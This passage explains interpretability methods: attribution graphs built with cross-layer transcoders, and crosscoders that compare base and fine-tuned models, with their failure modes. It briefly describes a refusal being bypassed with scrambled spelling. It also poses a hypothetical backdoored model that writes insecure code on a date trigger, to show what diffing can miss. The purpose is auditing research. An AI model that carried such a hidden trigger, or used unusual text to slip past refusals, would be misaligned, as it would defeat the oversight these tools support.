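Ameisen and colleagues published the interface for exploring graphs, but other researchers still needed open models, trained transcoders and code to compute the graphs. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library handles every step after training the transcoders, for models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also put it on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features, where users can build a graph for Gemma 2 without writing code. They released the library with per-layer transcoders for several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters, but with CLTs for only two small models, Gemma-2-2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama.

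Training more CLTs was the remaining obstacle. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library that trains CLTs and passes them to circuit-tracer. They trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Compression reduced the storage needed for the activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

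*CLT-Forge* reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores depend on the choice of prompts, which makes them hard to compare with scores from other papers. The example graph in *CLT-Forge* is for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', whereas Zhuo and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts whose next token is easy to predict.

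Zhuo and colleagues changed the sparsity rule. JumpReLU needs a penalty to control the number of active features, and finding the right penalty strength takes repeated training runs. The simplest alternative, Per-Layer TopK, keeps the same number of features active at every layer, but some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. In Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, a CLT with ten active features per layer left less than 4 per cent of the variance unexplained in the last layer and more than 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19.

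Cross-Layer TopK instead ranks the features of all layers together by activation times the joint norm of their decoder vectors, and keeps the top 360 on each token. The table compares four CLTs with 32,768 features per layer. For the JumpReLU version, Zhuo and colleagues used the penalty from Gemma Scope 2, which pushes the number of active features toward a chosen target. They set the target at 360 and ended with 452.

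| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK came first on every measure, though it led Per-Layer TopK in completeness by only 0.008. The scores are averages over 100 prompts, and Zhuo and colleagues give no margins of error. The practical benefit is clearer, as each training step ran 2.9 times as fast. The number of active features is known in advance, so the program can skip the decoder vectors of all the others.

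### What the error nodes hide

Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a program that searches a computer for passwords. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusal. The CLT had probably seen little text of this kind in training. This is a serious gap for safety research, because attempts to get around a model's refusals often use unusual text.

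Larger dictionaries leave less variance unexplained, but the improvement is slow. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11 per cent of its value. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features, though they tested only a fourfold range. Draye and colleagues instead tried to train directly for a higher replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

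A graph can also omit features whose inactivity matters, because it shows only active ones. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features active on either. This works when the researcher already has an idea of what to compare.

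### Why the model attends to a token

The researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, so the graph leaves out how the model computed them, which for some prompts is the interesting part. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but not that the model attended to that token because it followed an earlier "Aunt". When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

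Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover this. Before the scores are turned into an attention pattern, a head's score for a pair of tokens depends on a product of the residual streams at the two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

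contribution of features i and j = zᵢ zⱼ (dᵢ · M dⱼ)

Here feature i is active at the token that attends, feature j is active at the token it attends to, and M is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. In the example, we would expect a large term for the pair "this token is Aunt" and "the token before this one was Aunt".

The number of terms makes this difficult. With a hundred active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms, and several heads may contribute to the same result. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for a few meaningful directions in the space where a head compares tokens, and measures how much of each score these directions leave unexplained. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for examining attention heads. The open libraries have been slower to change. CLT-Forge still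 fixes the attention patterns, and Draye and colleagues list attention as an important next step.

### Beyond a single prompt

An attribution graph explains the model's answer to one prompt, and the model may use different features for the same purpose on another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In larger CLTs, the features were even more specific. Grouping features by hand hides this problem within one graph, but makes it harder to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. Hanna and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to combine graphs for many prompts into one account of a task.

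The fixed connection strengths between features offer a way around this, but many of the strong ones are accidental, as with per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjusted each strength V by how the two features activate on real text:

adjusted strength = V × average(zᵢ zⱼ) / average(zⱼ)

Here i is the earlier feature and j the later one. If they never activate together, the adjusted strength is zero. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest raw connections were to unrelated features. The adjustment removed many of these and kept a connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But it also removes a real connection when one feature always prevents another from activating, because the two are then never active together.

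Limiting the range of texts worked better. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition problems and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections among these features made sense. For example, features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both feed features for numbers that end in 5. The circuit from the graph for 36 + 59 was one case of a more general scheme. Few other tasks are so regular that a researcher can list all the possible inputs.

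### Steps that the graph leaves out

The short paths of a CLT can leave out steps in the original model's computation. In the Copenhagen example, the graph from the per-layer transcoders shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The CLT's graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does work that way, the CLT is unfaithful to it. In the toy model described earlier, a CLT likewise replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps.

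Results from Qwen3-8B suggest that CLTs for real models may do something similar. Under Cross-Layer TopK, most of layers 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active features per token, while the last layer had 0.9. Earlier features reconstruct much of the last layers' output, since they can write to additional layers with little penalty. Anything the last MLP layer newly computes from its input must then mostly end up in the error nodes or appear to come from earlier layers. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher replacement score to better reconstruction. Shorter paths could also have contributed, but the paper doesn't report path lengths.

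Interventions in the original model are the main safeguard, but they can't test every step. While the researcher holds the MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, steps within that range can't respond to the change, so the intervention can't show whether they are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues also usually chose the range that gave the largest effect.

Per-layer transcoders keep such steps visible, and circuit-tracer works with them too. But they were not clearly more faithful than the CLT in the tests on the 18-layer model. When Ameisen and colleagues changed an early feature, the per-layer transcoders had a smaller error than the CLT after one layer, but their errors then grew slightly faster. The directions of the responses were about equally accurate.

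## How does a crosscoder compare a model before and after fine-tuning?

A developer who has already examined one version of a model may only need to find out what changed in the next version, rather than explain it from scratch. Programmers use a "diff" tool to list the lines that differ between two versions of a program, and they review only those lines. Anthropic compares auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws when only 50 of them have changed.

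As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, OpenAI's Clarity team was the first to pose this problem for neural networks, in 2018. The team studied the networks' inner workings and later published *Zoom In*, an introduction to circuits. Chris Olah, a member of the team who also co-wrote the crosscoder note, presented model diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019.

Model diffing needs a description of the two models in which most things stay the same. Comparing their weights directly would be useless, because fine-tuning can change billions of weights slightly and nobody can read what those changes mean. There is some reason to hope that a suitable description exists. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning normally takes far less computation than the first stage of training,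 which gives the model its general knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuned models used much the same mechanisms as their base models, or had hidden abilities that were easy to restore. SAEs trained on a base model also mostly work on its fine-tuned versions. However, Minder and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

Most older methods for comparing networks score whole representations. In model stitching, a researcher feeds activations from one network into the later layers of another, through a small trained translation layer, and measures how well the combination performs. SVCCA, which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, finds directions in the two networks along which activations rise and fall together, and summarises how strongly they correlate. Differences that a linear transformation can undo, such as a rotation, do not affect the score.

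These methods measure how similar two layers are without identifying the concepts that differ. If fine-tuning added one feature for refusing requests and changed nothing else, the similarity score would barely change, and a researcher would still have to find the feature.

### One dictionary for two models

The crosscoder for this task has the same form as the one for several layers, with two models in place of the layers. Researchers run the base model and the chat model on the same text and record both activation vectors at each token, usually from the residual stream near the middle of the network. For the activations h_base and h_chat, the crosscoder computes

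z = ReLU(E_base h_base + E_chat h_chat + b)

ĥ_base = D_base z + c_base

ĥ_chat = D_chat z + c_chat

Training a crosscoder on two models amounts to joining their activation vectors end to end and training one SAE on the result. Each feature has a single activation per token, which depends on both models, and two decoder vectors, one for each model. Suppose a feature's decoder vector has length 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. When its activation is 3, it adds a vector of length 6 to the chat reconstruction and one of length 0.3 to the base reconstruction, so it describes almost nothing in the base model.

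The crosscoder is trained with the same loss as one that covers several layers, including an L1 penalty weighted by the sum of each feature's decoder norms. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up note from Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that features exclusive to one model don't appear if the penalty uses the joint norm instead.

*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) applies the procedure beyond chat models, to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to reason at length, and its base model. It uses the residual stream after layer 15 to look for features that make the reasoning model more or less likely to write "wait", a word that often comes before the model reconsiders a step.

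### Sorting features by relative decoder norm

After training, researchers sort the features by comparing the lengths of their two decoder vectors. If these lengths are n_base and n_chat, the version that Minder and colleagues use is

relative decoder norm = ½ × (1 + (n_chat − n_base) / max(n_chat, n_base))

If a feature's decoder vector has length 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the difference is 1.9. Dividing by the larger length gives 0.95, and adding 1 and then halving gives 0.975. A value of 1 means the feature has no decoder vector in the base model, 0 means it has none in the chat model, and 0.5 means the two lengths are equal.

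Other papers use a simpler formula, the chat model's share of the total length, n_chat / (n_base + n_chat). *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) puts the base model's length in the numerator instead. So does *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which also uses the share to compare more than two models at once. The chat model's share matches the earlier formula at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between.

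| Length in chat model | Length in base model | Difference formula | Share formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.952 |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.925 | 0.870 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.025 | 0.048 |

Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if its value is above 0.9, base-only if it is below 0.1 and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, which leaves some features unclassified. With their formula, a chat-only feature can have a base decoder vector up to a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector. With the share formula, the same cut-off would allow only a ninth, so the feature in the second row would no longer count as exclusive. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95. Counts of exclusive features from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

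The lengths also depend on the overall size of each model's activations. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat model they studied, which moved the whole distribution towards the chat side. A shared feature can be above 0.5 for this reason alone.

### What the comparison can detect

This procedure can at best find differences in what two models represent at one layer, on the text researchers supply. Fine-tuning might leave the middle layer almost unchanged but change how later layers use it. A crosscoder trained on the middle layer would then find few differences, even if the two models behaved very differently.

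The choice of training text matters just as much. Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever the prompt mentions a certain date. If the date never occurs in the crosscoder's training text, the two models may have nearly the same activations on all of it, and no feature will represent the hidden behaviour. Including a few examples may not be enough. Kassem and colleagues argue that standard crosscoders miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because these effects are small and rare. Representing them barely reduces the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder's features represent what the models have in common instead.

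As when a crosscoder is trained on several layers, the features describe activations and not computation. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether features exclusive to one model reflect changes in how the models process information or more superficial changes.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues first tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of both Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to produce it.

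A plot of the relative decoder norms showed three distinct clusters of features: those found only in the base model, those found only in the fine-tuned model and those shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, which together made up at most 1 per cent of the dictionary, as one would expect if fine-tuning changes little. However, Minder and colleagues later showed that the L1 penalty can itself produce such clusters, so the counts are not reliable on their own.

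Some features exclusive to the base model represented human-assistant conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have. One activated on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Lindsey and colleagues also found a few notable features exclusive to the fine-tuned model. In later work on smaller models resembling Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues modified the crosscoder's loss and found that most of the exclusive features concerned tool use or chatbot behaviour.

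Lindsey and colleagues admitted to cherry-picking their examples and said that most exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. They had more success starting from a token of interest and looking at the features active on it, many of which were clear. A researcher who already has a suspicious piece of text can do this, but it helps less with the original aim of model diffing, which is to read through a list of changes and notice something unexpected.

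Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why exclusive features are hard to interpret. In the smaller models, these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The researchers suspected that this happens because features compete for places in the dictionary. For example, suppose a feature lowers the squared error by 1 in each model it describes, but adds 0.4 per model to the penalty. A shared feature then lowers the loss by 1.2 on each token where it is active, and an exclusive feature by only 0.6. To reduce the total loss as much as a shared feature, an exclusive one has to be active more often, which it can do by responding to several concepts.

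They tested this idea on artificial activations with known features. When the crosscoder had 4,096 features to represent 450 true ones, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. When it had 1,024 features for 700 true ones, the exclusive features became more active. This supports the explanation, because even the largest dictionaries for real models are probably far too small to represent everything in those models. But a twofold advantage for shared features doesn't obviously account for a tenfold difference in activity, so competition may be only part of the reason.

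### Shared features that point in different directions

Relative decoder norm compares only the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors in the two models. If the vector is (1, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the chat model, the relative decoder norm is 0.5, so the feature counts as shared even though the two vectors are perpendicular. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also compared the directions of the shared features' decoder vectors.

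The directions agreed closely in almost all cases, which suggests that the feature represents the same concept and has the same function in both models. But for a few thousand features, the correlation was very low or even negative. There are about as many of these as there are features exclusive to either model, and a researcher who looked only at the clusters would miss them. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they didn't investigate further.

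Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that such features often activate in specific contexts and tend to respond to a single token. When they rotated the shared features in their artificial data, more of the crosscoder's shared features had decoder vectors that disagreed, which shows that a change of direction could produce the pattern. Another possible cause is that two different concepts, one in each model, occur on the same tokens and the crosscoder combines them into one feature. This could easily happen with a feature that responds to a single token.

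### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Anthropic doesn't release Sonnet's weights, so nobody outside the company could check the Sonnet result directly. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and published the crosscoder and the code.

Their crosscoder had 16,384 features and covered the residual stream at the middle layer. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They marked the speakers in these conversations with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" because Gemma's official chat format often disrupted the base model. This made the comparison fairer, but they suspected that some chat features are active mainly on the official format's special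 tokens. The crosscoder couldn't learn what happens on those tokens because its training data didn't include them.

An average token activated 81 features, and the crosscoder explained about 78 per cent of the variance in each model. The loss recovered was about 95 per cent measured against setting the activations to zero, but that is a weak baseline because zeroing a whole layer ruins a model. Replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised cross-entropy by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by more than a third on a typical token. Some differences between the models could lie in what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

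Kissane and colleagues' main results matched Anthropic's. The features formed the same three clusters, and the vast majority of shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors, with a few clear exceptions. They looked at a handful of features from each cluster and, like Lindsey and colleagues, reported the most interesting ones.

| Feature | Cluster | When it seems to activate |
|---|---|---|
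| 12698 | Base model only | When the assistant starts to answer an instruction |
| 2325 | Chat model only | At the end of an instruction, often just before the answer |
| 15 | Shared | At the end of an acronym in brackets |

The shared feature also makes a closing bracket more likely in both models. Shared features were often easier to interpret than exclusive ones, but less interesting. Kissane and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may have to replace the base model's representations of conversations with assistants, which would explain both feature 12698 and Anthropic's smartphone feature.

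A reader's comment under the post offers another explanation. Fine-tuning might make such a feature active all the time in the chat model. The crosscoder could then represent it there with the constant offset c_chat instead of a decoder vector, so the feature would look exclusive to the base model even though the chat model also has it.

*Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports another replication on the same two models. The replication used conversations from the same collection but took its general text from web pages. It also found readable features specific to the chat model, particularly among the features that helped least in reconstructing the base model's activations.

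### Why the counts are equal in one case and not the other

In Gemma, Kissane and colleagues found about 225 features exclusive to the chat model but only about 60 exclusive to the base model. The two numbers were similar in Sonnet, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers in their comparisons. The readable features exclusive to each model were also alike, and both sets included chatbot features. Kissane and colleagues couldn't tell whether their result differed because of Gemma itself or because of their training setup.

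The crosscoder doesn't seem to force the two models to have equal numbers of exclusive features. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built artificial data with more exclusive features in one model than in the other, the crosscoder recovered roughly the right proportions. They also considered whether too many chat transcripts in the training text might have produced chatbot features among both models' exclusive features. Training without transcripts reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20 per cent, but the two models still had equal numbers of them.

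Finally, they suggest that fine-tuning changes when a concept is active. For example, the concept of refusal might be active in the base model when an assistant declines a request, but in the chat model also depend on what the user asked. The crosscoder gives each feature a single activation per token, shared by both models, so one feature can't describe a concept that is active in only one of them. The crosscoder might instead learn two features, one exclusive to each model. In a simulation of this situation, concepts that were seldom active in both models at once did appear as exclusive features, in equal numbers for each model.

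If this is what happened in the Claude models, many of their exclusive features are familiar concepts used in new contexts, and fine-tuning introduced fewer new concepts than the number of exclusive features would imply. This can't fully explain the Gemma result, because even if each of the 60 base features had a partner in the chat model, about 165 chat features would be left over. Those numbers come from a single training run, and Barez and colleagues warn that SAE features vary from run to run, especially rare and context-specific ones. Training several crosscoders on Gemma with different random starting values would show whether the imbalance is stable.

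## Are the features found in only one model real?

Training shrinks a feature's base decoder vector to almost zero if the feature doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues made the reverse inference, taking a near-zero base decoder vector as a sign that the concept exists only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe two ways this inference can fail in their paper *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*. They later published the work at NeurIPS as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

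In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) recall that their own crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had made them suspicious. It had thousands of features exclusive to the chat model, but most looked like noise. They traced both failures to the L1 penalty.

### How the penalty erases a weak decoder vector

In complete shrinkage, the penalty drives a feature's decoder vector to zero in one model even though that model contains the concept. This happens when the concept is weaker in that model than in the other.

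Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and λ is 1. If the feature adds a vector of length s to a model's reconstruction, in the right direction, that model's share of the loss is

(strength − s)² + λ s

| Length s | Loss in the base model | Loss in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
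| 1.0 | 1.36 | 1.00 |

The loss is lowest when the feature writes with strength 0.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. Its relative decoder norm is therefore 1, as if the base model lacked the concept, although the true strengths would give 0.8. In general, the penalty reduces a feature's strength by λ/2, and a concept weaker than λ/2 disappears from the reconstruction.

This is the same shrinkage that makes an SAE's activations too small. In a crosscoder, it can also make a concept that fine-tuning only strengthened look like one that fine-tuning created. The 0.4 is still in the base model's activations, so it ends up in the reconstruction error.

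### How one concept becomes two features

The other failure is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses features exclusive to each model to represent a concept that both models have. Suppose the concept has the same direction in both models and strength 2 wherever it is present. It is present in both models on some tokens and in only one of them on others.

A readable dictionary would have three features for this concept, one for each case. But the crosscoder can also represent it with two. One is exclusive to the chat model and active whenever the chat model has the concept, and the other does the same for the base model. With decoder vectors of length 1, the two dictionaries compare as follows.

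| Where the concept is present | Penalty, three features | Penalty, two features | Active, three features | Active, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4λ | 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4λ | 1 | 2 |
| Chat model only | 2λ | 2λ | 1 | 1 |
| Base model only | 2λ | 2λ | 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, with the same L1 penalty on every token. The two-feature version also leaves room in the dictionary for another feature, so training can favor it when space is limited. A researcher would then find a feature with no base decoder vector and conclude that the concept is new, although the base model also represents the concept on many of the tokens where the feature is active.

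BatchTopK changes both calculations. It doesn't penalize length, so the base decoder vector in the shrinkage example can keep its 0.4. It also limits the number of active features, and on tokens where both models have the concept, the two-feature version uses two slots instead of one. Minder and colleagues therefore expected BatchTopK to favor the readable version, unless the harm from taking up an extra place in the dictionary outweighs the benefit of the saved slot. Dumas and colleagues think TopK or JumpReLU would probably work about as well.

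To apply the rule to a crosscoder, Minder and colleagues multiply each feature's activation by the sum of its two decoder norms and rank the features by the result. During training, they add a small loss term that brings dead features back into use.

### Measuring a feature's presence in each model

Decoder norms can't show either failure, because in both cases the norms themselves are wrong. Minder and colleagues therefore developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a feature is present in each model's activations, regardless of the crosscoder's own decoder vectors.

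Take a feature's chat decoder vector d and its activations z₁, z₂ and so on over many tokens. For each token there is also a target vector y, taken from one of the two models. Latent scaling finds the multiple β of the feature that fits the targets best, which is the β that minimises

‖β z₁ d − y₁‖² + ‖β z₂ d − y₂‖² + …

Multiplied out, this is

β² ‖d‖² (z₁² + z₂² + …) − 2β (z₁ (d · y₁) + z₂ (d · y₂) + …) + a constant

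The expression is a parabola in β, and setting its slope to zero gives

β = (z₁ (d · y₁) + z₂ (d · y₂) + …) / (‖d‖² (z₁² + z₂² + …))

Suppose d has length 1, the feature's activation is always 0 or 1, and the target contains the concept with strength α or not at all. Then the coefficient β is α times the fraction of the feature's active tokens on which the target contains the concept. For example, if α is 1 and the target contains the concept on three of ten active tokens, β is 0.3.

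Minder and colleagues compute the coefficient for two kinds of target, once for each model.

- For the error ratio, the target is what remains of the model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. The ratio is the base model's β divided by the chat model's. A high value indicates complete shrinkage, because the base model contains something in this direction that no feature has reconstructed.
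- For the reconstruction ratio, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model. A high value indicates latent decoupling, because other features are writing the concept into the base reconstruction.

Both ratios should be near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both models share equally. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-specific if its relative decoder norm is above 0.9, its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit probably has to be looser because a reconstruction is a sum of many decoder vectors, some of which will point partly along d by accident.

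Here is the calculation for an invented feature that has d = (1, 0) and no base decoder vector. It activates on two tokens with strengths 1 and 2, so the squared activations sum to 5. The middle columns give each target's dot product with d.

| Target | First token | Second token | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat activations minus other features | 1 | 2 | (1 + 4) / 5 = 1 |
| Base activations minus other features | 0.1 | 0.2 | (0.1 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.1 |
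| Chat reconstruction | 1 | 2 | (1 + 4) / 5 = 1 |
| Base reconstruction | 0 | 2 | (0 + 4) / 5 = 0.8 |

The feature passes the error test, with a ratio of 0.1, but fails the reconstruction test, with a ratio of 0.8. On the second token, another feature adds the same concept to the base reconstruction. The concept is missing from the base model only on the first token, which has less weight because the activation there is weaker.

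A higher relative decoder norm doesn't always mean that a feature is more specific to one model. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, feature 51408 activates on sensitive ethical questions that call for a balanced answer. Its relative decoder norm is 0.964 and its error ratio of 0.197 is just under the limit, but its reconstruction ratio is 0.590, so part of what it represents is also in the base model. Feature 57717, which activates when a user asks for something beyond the model's knowledge, has a lower relative decoder norm of 0.945. Yet its error ratio of 0.043 and reconstruction ratio of 0.243 are both well under the limits.

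Latent scaling can also wrongly classify a feature as chat-only, because it tests for the chat model's direction in both models. If fine-tuning has moved a concept to a new direction, the base model's coefficient will be low even though the base model has the concept.

### Most exclusive features fail the test

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 features, about 100 of which were active on an average token. Each was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chatbot conversations.

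| Relative decoder norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base only (below 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat only (above 0.9) | 3,176 | 134 |

Minder and colleagues count a chat-only feature as false if its ratio is above 0.6. By this criterion, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder are false, compared with 1 of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The three clear clusters that earlier researchers had treated as a finding about fine-tuning are therefore largely a product of the L1 penalty.

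The two crosscoders differed in more than their sparsity rule. The BatchTopK crosscoder's decoder vectors started at length 1 and the L1 crosscoder's at length 0.05, and Minder and colleagues found these choices crucial for successful training. The BatchTopK crosscoder also explained slightly more of the variance, about 88 per cent compared with about 84. Even so, the same pattern appeared in every pair of models they tried. "False" in the next table again means a ratio above 0.6.

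| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical fine-tuning | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

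BatchTopK raised no false alarms in the last two rows because it found no exclusive features, so these results are less of a success than they appear. A researcher who relied on the cut-off of 0.9 would conclude that medical fine-tuning had added nothing to the middle layer.

The cut-off is probably too strict for a BatchTopK crosscoder. Without a penalty on the length of decoder vectors, training doesn't push a nearly useless one to zero, so the relative decoder norm of a genuine chat feature can fall below 0.9. Using latent scaling with a limit of 0.4 on the ratios, Minder and colleagues counted 979 features in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, compared with 201 in the L1 crosscoder. For the medical model the counts were 55 and 21. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, relative decoder norm correlated strongly with the two ratios, at 0.73 and 0.87, so it is still useful for ranking features.

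They also tested the independently trained L1 crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which has 265 chat-only and 98 base-only features by their cut-offs. Some of the chat-only features were clearly distinct from the shared features, but many had high error ratios, which suggests complete shrinkage. The problem is therefore not limited to one training run.

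Pairs of exclusive features, one from each model, that point in nearly the same direction would be a more direct sign of latent decoupling. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma had 109 such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of them, the two features mostly had their strong activations on different tokens, while other pairs overlapped a great deal. But 109 pairs can explain only a small part of the 2,132 false features. For the rest, the concept must be spread over several base features or left in the reconstruction error.

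### Turning the base model into the chat model

These counts all depend on latent scaling, which Minder and colleagues designed with these two failures in mind. A second experiment tests the features by their effect on the chat model's output. If a set of features accounts for the difference between the two models, adding it to the base model's activations should make those activations work like the chat model's.

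The experiment has four steps.

1. Run both models on the same conversation and store their activations at the middle layer.
2. Add the chosen features to the base model's activations, using each feature's activation and its chat decoder vector.
3. Put the result into the chat model at that layer and run the remaining layers.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's normal ones.

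The KL divergence with no features added is the gap that adding features has to close. Minder and colleagues measured this gap on 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. They left out the first token of each answer and reported the next nine separately, because the gap over those nine was more than three times as large as over full answers. The opening of an answer largely determines, for example, whether the model will refuse.

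To test all the features together, they replaced the crosscoder's entire reconstruction of the base activations with its reconstruction of the chat activations, and kept the base model's reconstruction error. This closed 59 per cent of the gap over full answers and 78 per cent over the nine early tokens. The results were almost the same for the two crosscoders, so both had captured about the same information, and the L1 penalty had affected only how that information was divided into features.

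The researchers next took the 3,176 chat-only features of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder, and split each set in half by norm. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50 per cent of the early gap and the bottom half only 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half closed no more of the gap than the bottom half, and sometimes less. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the best half closed almost as much of the gap as the best half from BatchTopK.

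This is good evidence that the L1 crosscoder contains genuine chat features and that they can't be identified by their norms. Four of the readable features that Minder and colleagues describe from that crosscoder, including 57717, ranked 2,558th or lower out of 3,176 by relative decoder norm. For BatchTopK, the result supports using the norm to rank features but provides little evidence about the cut-off of 0.9, since only 134 of the 3,176 features were above it.

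### What the crosscoder leaves out

Minder and colleagues also tried the reverse replacement, keeping the base model's reconstruction and replacing only its reconstruction error with the chat model's. Over full answers, this closed slightly more of the gap than replacing the features had. Dumas and colleagues put both shares at about 60 per cent.

The two percentages add up to more than 100 because KL divergence isn't proportional to distance. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the distance, so moving the activations halfway from the base model's to the chat model's would close about 75 per cent of the gap in KL divergence. Closing 59 per cent of it thus means covering less than half the distance. A crosscoder that explains almost 90 per cent of the variance in each model can therefore still miss much of the difference between them, since most of what it explains is common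 to both.

The error did less than half as well as the features on the early tokens. The features seem to capture how the chat model starts an answer better than how it continues one.

### Features that pass

The exclusive features of the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. Minder and colleagues formed a hypothesis about each feature from passages that activate it and tested the hypothesis on short prompts they wrote. Several of these prompts come in pairs that differ in only one respect.

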